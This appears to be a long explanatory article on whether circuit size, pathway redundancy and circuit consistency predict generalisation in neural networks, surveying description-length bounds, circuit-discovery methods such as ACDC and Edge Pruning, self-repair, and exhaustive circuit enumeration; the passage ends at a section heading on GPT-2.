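# Whether circuit size and pathway count predict generalisation in neural networks

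## The hypothesis and the ideas behind it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes until the function reproduces a set of examples. Two networks can reproduce the same examples equally well and still differ widely on inputs outside that set. One proposed explanation is that a network generalises better when fewer distinct computational pathways lead to the same prediction, and that surplus pathways are a sign that the network has memorised its training data. This hypothesis has no settled name or founding paper. Parts of it appear in interpretability research (the study of what happens inside trained networks), in learning theory and in debates about how networks represent concepts, and its proponents do not always mean the same thing by it.

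Generalisation means correct performance on inputs that were not used in training. Unless stated otherwise, those inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples. Memorisation means fitting the training examples one by one, in a way that does not carry over to new inputs. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare compare it to a filing cabinet that stores each training example with its answer, and so has no answer for a new example. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes how Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained successful image classifiers on entirely random labels, which the classifiers could learn only by memorising them, and did. With true labels, the same kind of network generalises well. A network's capacity to memorise is therefore a poor guide to whether it will generalise, and the difference must lie in the solution that training finds.

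### Circuits and pathways

To compare solutions, researchers draw the network as a computational graph. *Reason to Rote* (2025), a study of memorisation in language models, describes the usual scheme. Each node is a component, such as an attention head (which moves information between positions in a text) or an MLP layer (a block of neurons that works on each position separately), and each edge is the input that one component receives from another. A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that is enough to reproduce a given behaviour with the rest disabled. To disable, or ablate, a component, researchers set its output to zero, to its average, or to the value it had on another input, then check how the prediction changes.

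In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues set out three criteria for an ideal circuit: it performs as well as the whole network, the network loses the ability without it, and it contains no superfluous parts. The second criterion is hard to meet in a redundant network, which has several pathways, or groups of components that can each produce the same prediction. Suppose two pathways share no components and each is enough to produce the right answer. Removing either one leaves the other working, so neither meets the criterion. This kind of redundancy seems common in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* studies circuit discovery in these models and reports circuits with strong performance and very little shared structure on a range of common benchmark tasks.

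### Three versions of the hypothesis

In a network that adds two-digit numbers, the circuit size for 23 + 48 is the number of neurons the network needs to get that sum right. Redundancy is whether another group of neurons, with few or no members in common with the first, would also produce 71 on its own. Circuit consistency is whether the same neurons handle both 23 + 48 and 61 + 17. These quantities can vary independently. For example, a network could have one small circuit for all sums and ten spare copies of it, or a hundred circuits for a hundred families of sums and no spares.

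In the size version of the hypothesis, networks with smaller circuits generalise better. Among networks with equal training accuracy, the one with the smallest circuit for the task should make the fewest errors on new inputs, and a network's circuit should shrink as it moves from memorising to generalising during training. Friedland, Metere and Krell (2018) made a similar argument about whole networks in *A Practical Approach to Sizing Neural Networks*. They treat memorisation as the worst case of generalisation, calculate how many bits of labels a network can store (one per parameter for a single neuron), and warn that a network larger than its data require generalises less well. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, considers parameter count a poor measure of complexity, since larger networks can often be stored in less memory after training than smaller ones.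 A large network may contain a small circuit, so evidence about network size does not apply directly to circuit size.

The redundancy version of the hypothesis holds that a memorising network has spare pathways to the same prediction. If this is right, ablating one sufficient circuit in a memorising network should often leave the prediction intact because another pathway takes over, while doing the same in a generalising network should destroy it. The size version implies instead that memorising networks are fragile. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that a memorising network uses more of its units, so losing a randomly chosen unit is more likely to do damage. The two versions could hold for different networks, but a single ablation result cannot support both.

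In the consistency version, a network generalises when it applies the same circuit to all inputs of a task, and fails to when it uses a different circuit for each group of inputs. Circuits extracted on different inputs should therefore overlap more in networks that generalise better. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) make a similar case in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They suspect that ordinary training splits the knowledge behind one concept into disconnected pieces, each used in its own context, and they compare the result to spaghetti code full of copied and slightly altered logic. If one module does the arithmetic for calculus problems and another does it for physics, a better method learned for calculus doesn't carry over to physics. The damage should be worst where training examples are scarce, because a general principle that the network has tied to other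 contexts can't help there. Kumar and colleagues call the pieces redundant, but in the terms used here their complaint is mostly about consistency, because the pieces serve different inputs and may not be able to replace one another.

The evidence comes from comparing two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images over many generations. The other was trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. Their outputs match, but their internal structures look very different, and changing single weights in the bred network tends to alter the skull in coherent ways, such as opening its mouth. The comparison shows that networks can perform equally well with different internal organisation. It doesn't show whether that organisation affects generalisation,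 because the picture already covers every input the network can receive, leaving no new inputs to test.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, give a simple example with the function y = |x|. A network of ReLUs, neurons that pass on positive values and output zero for the rest, can build this function exactly by adding a part for positive x to a part for negative x. A single later weight k can then set the slope on both sides, giving y = k|x|, and the hand-built network is correct for every x. Most such networks trained from scratch fit the curve within the training interval but do not extend it systematically outside. Even in the simplest hand-built network, different neurons are active to the left and right of zero and only the next step is shared, so whether it has one circuit or two depends on how finely one draws the graph. The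 paper's later experiments measure how much a network forgets during further training, so for generalisation the example is only an illustration.

### Where the idea comes from

Researchers linked simplicity to generalisation long before they became interested in circuits. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) trace the link to the 1960s, when Kolmogorov defined an object's complexity as the length of the shortest program that outputs it and Solomonoff developed a theory of prediction that favours short programs. Hinton and van Camp (1993) and Schmidhuber (1997) later proposed ways to steer neural networks towards low complexity.

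Later work turned from whole networks to their parts. Morcos and colleagues connected description length to the number of units a network relies on. *Circuit-Based Intrinsic Methods to Detect Overfitting* (2019) associated memorising with examples that contain many patterns few other examples share, but gave no theoretical bound to support this. Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis: gradient descent prefers general circuits*, suggested that SGD is biased towards circuits that serve many examples, and offered this as an explanation of grokking, in which test accuracy rises long after training accuracy has become perfect. Two weeks later, answering a question from Hebbar (2022) in *Favorite / most obscure research on understanding DNNs?*, Pope wrote that he was not certain the hypothesis was correct. Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues, in *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*, propose a related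 mechanism for language models. When several training examples push the weights in the same direction, the network learns a solution that those examples share, and shared solutions generalise. Pope's and Mircea's proposals belong with the consistency version. Neither gives a reason to expect that a spare copy of a general circuit would do harm.

### The argument from description length

The most rigorous support for the hypothesis comes from the older, compression-based part of this history. Write K for the Kolmogorov complexity of the function a network computes, in bits, with the programming language fixed in advance. Let N be the number of training examples and δ a small failure probability of one's choosing. Goldblum and colleagues and Wilson both state a bound which, for error rates, comes to the following. With probability at least 1 − δ,

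test error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2N)

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality. For one function chosen before seeing the data, the probability that the true error exceeds the training error by more than t is at most e^(−2Nt²). Training chooses among many functions, so the proof divides the permitted failure probability δ among them. A function with a K-bit description gets the share δ · 2^(−K), and the shares add up to at most δ as long as no description is the beginning of another. Setting e^(−2Nt²) equal to the share and solving for t gives the added term, which is larger for longer descriptions because their shares are smaller.

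For example, suppose each input consists of 40 bits, each written as +1 or −1, and the correct label is the product of three of them, always the same three. This task, called sparse parity, is also often used to study how networks move from memorising to generalising. There are 9,880 ways to choose 3 positions out of 40, so specifying the rule takes log2(9,880), or about 13 bits. With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 0.08. Therefore, with 95% confidence, a network that has found the rule and makes no training errors has a test error of at most 8%.

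If the 1,000 labels are random instead, a lookup table needs one bit per label, or 1,000 bits in all, and the added term rises to 0.59. This guarantees nothing useful, because guessing by coin toss has an error of only 0.5. The 1,000 bits are also an underestimate, since they leave out the bits needed to record which input each label belongs to.

A network is unlikely to need many fewer bits than a table to store random labels. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) points out that a function that reproduces the labels is itself a compressed copy of them, and almost no random sequence can be compressed. With the numbers above, its inequality gives a minimum of about 994 bits for any function that fits the labels perfectly, again with 95% probability.

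The argument then moves from bits to circuit size, and this step is looser. Describing a circuit means listing its components, connections and weights, so a circuit with fewer parts usually has a shorter description. Morcos and colleagues argue that the memorising network should use more of its capacity, and therefore more units, because its minimum description is longer. They call this a rough intuition, which is fair, because a few neurons with very precise weights can hold more bits than many neurons with coarse ones.

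The bound is harder to apply to a real network than to the toy case because nobody can compute K. Wilson suggests compressing the trained network and using the file size, which can only overestimate K. With 1,000 examples, the added term reaches one half at about 717 bits, the size of 22 ordinary 32-bit weights. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) explains that compressing the raw weights works badly because they still contain random information from their starting values and from training. More sophisticated schemes do much better. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the error of a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Researchers disagree about how much of everyday generalisation such bounds explain. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* mentions one compression study whose bounds still favour models with fewer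 parameters, although larger models do better in practice. Wilson answers that recent bounds become tighter as models grow.

### What the bound leaves open

A short description is sufficient but not necessary for generalisation. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 training labels in the parity task are wrong, and that a network learns the three-bit rule and memorises the 50 exceptions. Listing the exceptions takes about 2,000 bits (40 for each input), which makes the added term about 0.8. Yet the network is wrong on only 50 of about 1.1 trillion possible inputs. This is an extreme case of benign overfitting, in which memorised exceptions distort the function only for inputs close to them. Memorising exceptions may even protect the general rule, since the rule then doesn't have to change to fit them. A network can therefore devote a lot of circuitry to memorisation and still generalise almost perfectly,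 so a large circuit or a high number of circuits does not by itself show that it will fail to generalise.

The bound depends even less on redundancy, because duplicate circuits add little to the description length. To describe a network with k identical copies of a circuit, we describe the circuit once and add the number of copies, which takes about log2(k) bits. A hundred copies of the three-bit rule take about 7 more bits than one copy, which raises the added term from 0.08 to 0.09. Ten distinct pathways that each need a separate 13-bit description take about 133 bits, which raises the term to 0.22.

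K depends only on the function the network computes, so even distinct pathways do not necessarily increase it. If ten differently built pathways give the same answer on every possible input, the shortest description of their common function is still 13 bits long, and the guarantee is as good as for one pathway. The pathways lengthen the description only if they disagree on some input, for instance because they all fit the training examples but handle new inputs differently.

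The bound also applies only to the distribution that the training examples came from. Lehman and Stanley observe that the function |x| coincides with a repeating triangle wave between −1 and 1. Both functions have short descriptions, and either would generalise perfectly within that interval. They differ outside it, so at most one of them can be the function the experimenter intended.

### The case for several pathways

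Redundancy could also improve generalisation by averaging out errors. Suppose k pathways estimate the same quantity, each with an error of mean zero and variance σ². If the errors are independent, the mean of the k estimates has an error variance of σ²/k, so four pathways halve the typical error. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance is ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/k. Exact copies have ρ = 1, so averaging them brings no gain. At ρ = 0.5, averaging cannot reduce the variance below σ²/2, however many pathways there are.

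Ensembles, which average the predictions of separately trained models, work on this principle. Wilson cites them as an example of very flexible models that still have low variance. Something similar may happen inside a single network. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) found groups of neurons in wide image classifiers that carry the same information and differ only by independent noise. They attribute part of the benefit of width to averaging over these groups. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (2025) goes further and treats redundancy as an intrinsic property of such representations that contributes to both robustness and generalisation.

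The averaging argument and the description-length argument conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different kinds of pathway. Pathways that carry the same rule with independent noise have a short description once the noise is rounded away, and they are worth averaging. If each pathway carries a different makeshift rule, the description is a long one, and averaging helps only to the extent that the pathways' mistakes on new inputs are unrelated. Counting pathways does not distinguish the two kinds, so an experimenter who finds ten pathways to one prediction has to check whether they still agree on inputs from outside the training set before using the number as evidence for or against the hypothesis.

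## How pathways are counted

Researchers count pathways indirectly, through ablation. They can remove parts one at a time or several together, start from the intact network or a disabled one, and test one input or thousands. These choices determine whether the resulting number measures circuit size, redundancy or consistency.

### The size of one circuit

The simplest procedure, common in small networks, is to prune neurons. The experimenter disables the neuron whose removal changes the output least, repeats this with the remaining neurons, and stops before accuracy falls below a chosen level. The number of neurons left is the circuit size. Work on sparse parity uses a measure of this kind, called effective sparsity. The count is an upper limit on the size of the smallest sufficient circuit, because another order of removal might have left fewer neurons. It also does not measure redundancy.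 If a network contains ten copies of a three-neuron circuit, pruning removes nine of them and leaves three neurons, the same number as in a network with one copy.

In language models, researchers more often count connections. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search for circuits with an algorithm named ACDC. One of their test cases was a year-comparison task for GPT-2 Small, a language model with 117 million parameters. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the model continues with a two-digit number above 17. A corrupted version of the prompt changes the starting year to 1501, which removes this constraint.

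ACDC starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it takes the incoming edges one at a time and replaces each edge's value with the value from the corrupted prompt. If this moves the predictions away from those of the full network by less than a set threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. Otherwise it restores the edge. Conmy and colleagues measure the change in predictions by KL divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ more. For the year task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

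That number comes from one setting of the procedure. A higher threshold removes more edges, and the results depend heavily on the choice of corrupted inputs. On two tiny networks whose true circuits Conmy and colleagues knew in advance, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. In one of their test cases, even the order in which the algorithm went through the edges affected the outcome.

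ACDC needs a separate run of the network for every edge, which is too slow for large models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of all edges at once from gradients:

effect of corrupting an edge ≈ (x̃ − x) · ∂L/∂x

Here x is the activation on the normal prompt, x̃ the activation on the corrupted one, and L a score for the network's output. The experimenter ranks the edges by this estimate and keeps the top k. Because the experimenter chooses the circuit size, a fair comparison between networks requires raising k for each network until all the circuits reach the same faithfulness. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the normal input.

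*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) proposes Edge Pruning, which finds a circuit by training a mask for each edge. The mask z lies between 0 and 1, and the component at the end of the edge receives z times the normal activation plus (1 − z) times the corrupted one. The model's weights stay frozen while gradient descent adjusts the masks, with one term that rewards faithfulness and another that pushes masks towards zero. After training, masks above a cut-off are set to 1 and the rest to 0.

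Bhaskar and colleagues compared the methods on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Given a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the café, and Tom gave a book to", the model should continue with "Anna". With 30 sentence templates, Edge Pruning found a circuit in GPT-2 Small with 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method needed for the same faithfulness. The network and the task were the same, so the difference came entirely from the search method. A study that finds circuits half as large in networks that generalise better therefore has to use the same method on every network, and even then the method may work better on some networks than on others.

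Published circuits can also be larger than necessary. Shi and colleagues turned their three criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits from the literature. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full network should each outscore the other on about half of the inputs. In the independence test, the score of the network without the circuit should be statistically independent of the full network's score. In the minimality test, they add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the added edges and measure the change. An edge of the original circuit is unnecessary if removing it causes no more change than removing the added edge.

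Two circuits that researchers had built into networks passed all three tests. Of the other four, which came from trained networks, the circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed independence and minimality, the one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality, and those for IOI and year comparison passed none. About half of the edges in the year-comparison circuit, and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit, could be removed without reducing faithfulness.

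A network would fail the independence test if it were redundant, but also if researchers had missed part of its circuit. The result also depends on the type of ablation. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, knocking out the circuits for IOI and year comparison did more damage than knocking out the whole model. This did not happen when they replaced activations with zeros.

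### Two pathways, one output

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a toy OR gate to illustrate the problem with redundancy. Two attention heads, A1 and A2, each send the value 1 to a unit that computes m(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where x is the sum of its inputs. The output is 1 whether both heads are active (x = 2) or only one is (x = 1), and it drops to 0 only when both are off. Chen and colleagues also build an AND gate, m(x) = ReLU(x − 1), and an additive unit in which A2 contributes 1.5 instead of 1.

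| Type of unit | Both heads | Only A1 | Only A2 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Additive | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

An experimenter who ablates the heads of the OR gate one at a time sees no change and concludes that neither matters. If the experimenter instead starts with both heads disabled, so the output is 0, and restores only one, the output becomes 1 whichever head it is, so restoring finds both. In a language model, restoring means running the corrupted prompt and putting back activations from the normal prompt one component at a time. For the AND gate, ablating either head changes the output but restoring only one does not, so only ablation finds the heads. Both procedures find both heads of the additive unit.

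The automated methods fail on the OR gate in different ways. ACDC tests A1 first and removes it because the output doesn't change. Removing A2 as well would collapse the output, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit contains only one head, and the search order determines which. Edge Pruning also keeps one head, depending on the starting values of the masks. EAP finds neither, because m is flat at x = 2 and its gradient there is zero. The averaging in EAP-IG would help here. If both heads rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so each head scores 0.5.

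Chen and colleagues use the asymmetry to sort edges in real models. They class edges that only restoration detects as OR edges, those that only ablation detects as AND edges, and the rest as additive. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), a study of how circuits change during later training of language models, uses the same scheme. In GPT-2 Small on the IOI task, the OR edges into a component came almost exclusively from heads that do the same job, which fits the idea that these heads are interchangeable backups. Removing a single OR edge barely changed the output, but this is partly true by construction, since an edge was labelled OR only if ablation had failed to detect it.

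Redundancy also makes circuits vary from run to run. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 IOI circuits of about 1,000 edges with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair of circuits differed. Combining ablation with restoration lowered the average difference by about 22 edges for ACDC and 90 for Edge Pruning. But the number of OR edges is not a reliable measure of redundancy, because it depends on the extraction method. In the same model, ACDC produced roughly equal numbers of all three kinds of edge, while EAP and Edge Pruning produced far fewer OR edges than additive ones.

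### Removing components together

Joint ablation removes two components at once and compares the damage with the sum of the damage from removing each alone. In the table, removing either head of the OR gate alone does no damage, but removing both does damage of 1. Joint damage greater than the sum therefore indicates a backup. For the AND gate, removing either component does damage of 1 and so does removing both, so the joint damage is half the sum. For the additive unit, the separate damage of 1 and 1.5 adds up to the joint damage of 2.5.

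In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) interprets such numbers in the opposite way. Kendiukhov removed pairs and triples of features (patterns in the activations) from Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. The joint effect on later features was about 0.74 of the sum of the individual effects for pairs and 0.59 for triples. Removing a third feature after the first two had very little additional effect. Kendiukhov concludes that the features are redundant copies and that the model has no gates that need several of them at once.

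In the toy example, interchangeable pathways would give a ratio above 1. A pure AND gate gives 1/2 for pairs and 1/3 for triples, and the reported ratios lie between those values and 1. They are a better fit for features that depend on one another, or for a later feature that has already switched off and cannot fall any further, than for spare pathways. There were only eight triples, all in one model. Classifying a paper's result therefore requires checking whether the joint damage was more or less than the sum of the separate damages, even if the title includes the word "redundancy".

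Testing pathways in pairs can also miss redundancy. If a network has three interchangeable pathways, ablating any one or two of them leaves the output intact, and only ablating all three reveals them. GPT-2 Small's 32,000 edges form about 512 million pairs, so researchers can test only a selection.

Even with complete knowledge of a network, the number of pathways depends on how one counts them. Suppose a computation has three stages, each with two interchangeable heads, and any choice of one head per stage is enough to produce the right answer. The six heads then form 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 minimal circuits, but at most two of these can be chosen without sharing a head. A paper that lists every minimal circuit would report 8, while redundancy, measured as the number of separate pathways, is 2. With ten stages, these numbers would be 1,024 and 2.

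### Self-repair

In the toy OR gate, both heads do the same thing whether or not the other is present. In real language models, however, later components can change their behaviour when an earlier one is disabled, which researchers call self-repair. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found it while working out the IOI circuit by hand in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Three attention heads, which they named name movers, copy the right name to the output. When they disabled all three, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because other heads, the backup name movers, copied the name instead.

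McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that a later attention layer could compensate for the loss of an earlier one in a larger language model. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training, so dropout cannot fully explain it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found this kind of compensation, called self-repair, in several families of models. They describe it as incomplete and noisy, and on some prompts it more than makes up for the loss.

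Self-repair distorts counts in both directions. Suppose the right answer has a score of 4, of which one head supplies 3. After that head is ablated, a later head raises its own contribution by 2, so the score drops by only 1. An experimenter who relies on this drop will rank the ablated head far too low and may leave it out of the circuit. Holding all later components at their original values during the ablation avoids this problem. The score then drops by 3, and the difference between the two drops measures the repair.

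Counting every repair as a pathway can overstate the number of pathways. A backup head that contributes almost nothing in the intact network is not one of the routes that network used to reach its prediction, although it could become one. Some repair involves no backup component. Before the final step, a language model rescales its activations to a standard size. Removing a head that contributed a lot shrinks the total, so the rescaling magnifies what is left, including the evidence for the right answer. Rushing and Nanda identify this as one of the mechanisms of repair. An experimenter who sees the prediction survive the ablation might infer a second pathway where the model has only one.

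In the IOI case, the heads copy names from whatever sentence the model receives, so the backups support a general rule and do not indicate that the model has memorised particular sentences. A backup is therefore not always evidence of memorisation, but this one case does not show how common backups are in memorising networks.

### Grouping the circuits of different inputs

To measure consistency, the experimenter finds a circuit for each input and computes how similar each pair of circuits is, usually with the Jaccard index. This is the number of components the two circuits share divided by the number of distinct components in either circuit. Two circuits of ten components that share eight have an index of 8/12, or 0.67. A clustering algorithm then groups inputs whose circuits are similar enough, and the number of groups is an estimate of how many different circuits the network uses.

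The pathway count depends on the cut-off. The two circuits above count as one pathway at a cut-off of 0.6 and as two at 0.7. Larger circuits also overlap more by chance. Two random circuits that each cover 10% of a network have an index of about 0.05, but if each covers 30%, the index rises to about 0.18. Researchers comparing networks with circuits of different sizes have to correct for this, or larger circuits will look more consistent than they are.

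In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured reuse directly, without clustering. They studied six tasks, from addition to school science questions, in five language models with two to four billion parameters. For each of 1,000 inputs per task, they took the top 10% of units by EAP-IG score as that input's circuit. The task circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of these circuits. Reuse is the average share of units in an input's circuit that are also in the task circuit.

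The median reuse was 88.6% when the units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, but 3.9% when they were individual neurons. An advocate of the consistency version could therefore call the same model highly consistent or hardly consistent, depending on which units are used.

Circuits of whole components recur across inputs but are not specific to a task. Li and Subramani removed each task's circuit and compared the loss of accuracy on that task with the average loss from removing the circuits of other tasks. The difference was only 0.7 percentage points for components, but 29.4 for neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were MLP blocks, which probably do work that any prompt requires. Removing a neuron circuit reduced accuracy much more on its own task than on others, except in the case of IOI, where accuracy did not change.

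Using a finer unit doesn't resolve the conflict. Li and Subramani studied one model using features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into more interpretable parts. The circuits they found were about as task-specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent. The attribution method matters at least as much as the size of the unit. EAP-IG and relevance patching circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23 at the component level, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

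Li and Subramani also followed a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, through its training. Reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens of text and declined afterwards. Accuracy on the tasks stayed near chance for most of the training, so the early circuits may have had little to do with solving them. The decline therefore may not count against the consistency version, under which reuse should rise as a model learns general rules. The paper leaves open whether high reuse on one task predicts generalisation to related tasks.

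### Why the smallest circuit is out of reach

All the methods for finding circuits take shortcuts, because even a network with 100 neurons has about 10^30 possible subsets of neurons. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that a cleverer search could not avoid this problem in general, unless a widely held conjecture of computer science is false. Their proof is for multi-layer perceptrons, the basic type of neural network.

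Adolfi and colleagues' central problem is to decide whether a network contains a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on one given input. A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it, but finding one is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm for it that stays fast as the network grows. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, even checking a proposed circuit is hard. The difficulty remains for shallow networks. The researchers also rule out several kinds of efficient approximation, such as an algorithm whose circuits never exceed the smallest size by more than a fixed number of neurons.

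Redundancy is also hard to establish, because counting the sufficient circuits in a network is intractable in general, and so is deciding whether a behaviour survives the removal of any k neurons from a given set. The second problem is feasible when the set is small. A set of 15 neurons has only 32,768 subsets, so researchers can enumerate small circuits exhaustively.

Fast methods can find a quasi-minimal circuit, which is sufficient and contains at least one neuron whose removal breaks it. Deleting neurons in any order until the output changes, then putting the last one back, produces such a circuit. Every other neuron in the circuit may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC does well on such problems but is unlikely to solve the harder ones, which would explain why Shi and colleagues could remove so many edges from published circuits. The proofs concern the worst case,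 and trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the available evidence is against this.

A circuit from which nothing more can be removed may still not be the smallest one. Suppose a single neuron and a chain of three neurons can each produce the answer. If the search deletes the single neuron first, it ends with the chain. All three remaining neurons are then necessary, so the circuit is minimal, but it is three times as large as the smallest one.

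A circuit can contain a smaller sufficient circuit even when removing any single component makes it unfaithful. Suppose three heads contribute +1, −1 and +1 to an output of 1, and a circuit counts as faithful if its output is within 0.5 of that. Removing the negative head gives 2, and removing either positive head gives 0, so the circuit needs all three heads by this test. But removing the negative head and one positive head gives 1, so the remaining head is faithful on its own. The IOI circuit contains heads that lower the score of the correct name, and Shi and colleagues found that its faithfulness rises and falls as they remove more edges.

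### What it takes to predict generalisation

A circuit measure predicts generalisation if it ranks networks in roughly the order of their test errors. Kendall's tau is a common way to quantify this. A pair of networks agrees if the one with the smaller circuit also has the lower test error. Tau is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. Five networks form ten pairs, so if eight agree and two disagree, tau is 0.6. A large tau can easily arise by chance when there are few networks. With ten networks, two unrelated quantities produce a tau beyond ±0.5 about one time in twenty. With 100 networks, they produce a tau beyond about ±0.13 equally often.

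A high tau can still mislead if something else affects both quantities. Weight decay can separately shrink circuits and lower the test error. Wider networks have room for more copies of a circuit and often generalise better, which could make redundancy look beneficial even if the copies don't affect generalisation. More training data or longer training can also change both the circuits and the test error. The comparison therefore has to hold width, data size, training length and regularisation fixed, or vary one of them at a time. Networks that differ only in their random starting weights may have very similar test errors, so stricter controls require more networks.

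Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) established the method for such comparisons in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 image classifiers, systematically varying width, depth, weight decay and other settings, and evaluated over 40 measures, including weight norms and sharpness (how quickly the error rises as the weights are perturbed). To control for the effects of the settings, they also computed Kendall's tau within groups of networks that differed in only one setting, then averaged the results. Several weight-norm measures ranked networks in the wrong order, while some sharpness measures did well.

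Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues argued in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) that a measure that explains generalisation should work in every setting. They therefore looked at the worst cases as well as the averages, and found that measures with good averages could fail badly in the worst cases. A competition at the NeurIPS conference the same year asked entrants to predict generalisation in networks they had not seen. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues later weakened the case for sharpness in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023). They found that in newer architectures and larger tasks, sharpness tracked training settings such as the learning rate more than it tracked generalisation.

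Circuit measures carry the same risk, and they have more settings to choose from. Three search methods, five thresholds, two grains and two types of ablation make 60 versions of "circuit size". If none of them were related to test error, about three would still pass a significance test at the 5% level. Researchers therefore have to choose a version before they look at the test errors, or confirm the result on networks they did not use to choose it.

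## Experiments that tested every subset of a circuit

A set of 12 neurons has 2^12 = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test one by one. Exhaustive tests avoid the shortcuts that methods such as ACDC take, and they come closest to literally counting pathways. Researchers have run them on tiny networks and on small, preselected parts of language models.

### Small networks trained on logic gates

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether a network's behaviour has only one explanation in terms of circuits. They trained multi-layer perceptrons with two inputs, two hidden layers of k neurons each and one output to compute logic gates, including XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. They then listed the possible circuits and ran each one with the rest of the network deleted. A circuit counted as perfect if it made no errors.

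One XOR network with k = 3 had 85 perfect circuits, and another had 59. Most circuits also had many possible interpretations, meaning ways to assign a logic gate to each neuron that fit its activations. The 85 circuits averaged about 536 interpretations each. For example, suppose a neuron adds its two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if activations above 0.5 count as "true", and AND if the threshold is 1.5.

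The 85 circuits do not represent 85 separate pathways, because two circuits count as different if they differ in a single connection, and a perfect circuit may contain connections it doesn't need. If one minimal circuit in this 18-connection network keeps working perfectly when any combination of six other connections is added, the circuit and its variants make up 2^6 = 64 perfect circuits. A network with only one separate pathway can therefore have many perfect circuits.

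No network had exactly one interpretation, and the median number per network rose from 38 at k = 2 to 910,000 at k = 5, although the gates were equally simple at every size. These figures are lower bounds, since Méloux and colleagues searched only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. The number of circuits grew more slowly than the number of interpretations, because every extra neuron multiplies the possible interpretations.

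Training affected the counts in several ways:

- Networks trained on slightly noisy inputs had fewer perfect circuits than networks trained on clean ones, 28.6 on average against 52.3. But each circuit had more interpretations, so the total number of interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000.
- Networks that saw some inputs much more often than others had more circuits. The fitted trend falls below zero for evenly balanced data, so only its direction is informative.
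- Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer interpretations per gate, up to four gates.
- Training to a lower error did not reduce the number of circuits. Networks stopped at a very high error had fewer.

The results for noise and unbalanced data fit the hypothesis if one counts circuits. Training with noise forces a network to give the right output in a region around each input, which is a modest form of generalisation, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that better generalisation may reduce the number of explanations. However, they did not compare the counts with test error, and the network sees all four clean inputs of a two-input gate in training. They also found several explanations in untrained networks that computed a gate by chance. These networks had not memorised anything, so a high count alone cannot be a sign of memorisation.

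To check a larger case, the researchers trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They searched only its last few layers, which were small enough to search in full, and found 3,209 valid circuits there.

### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

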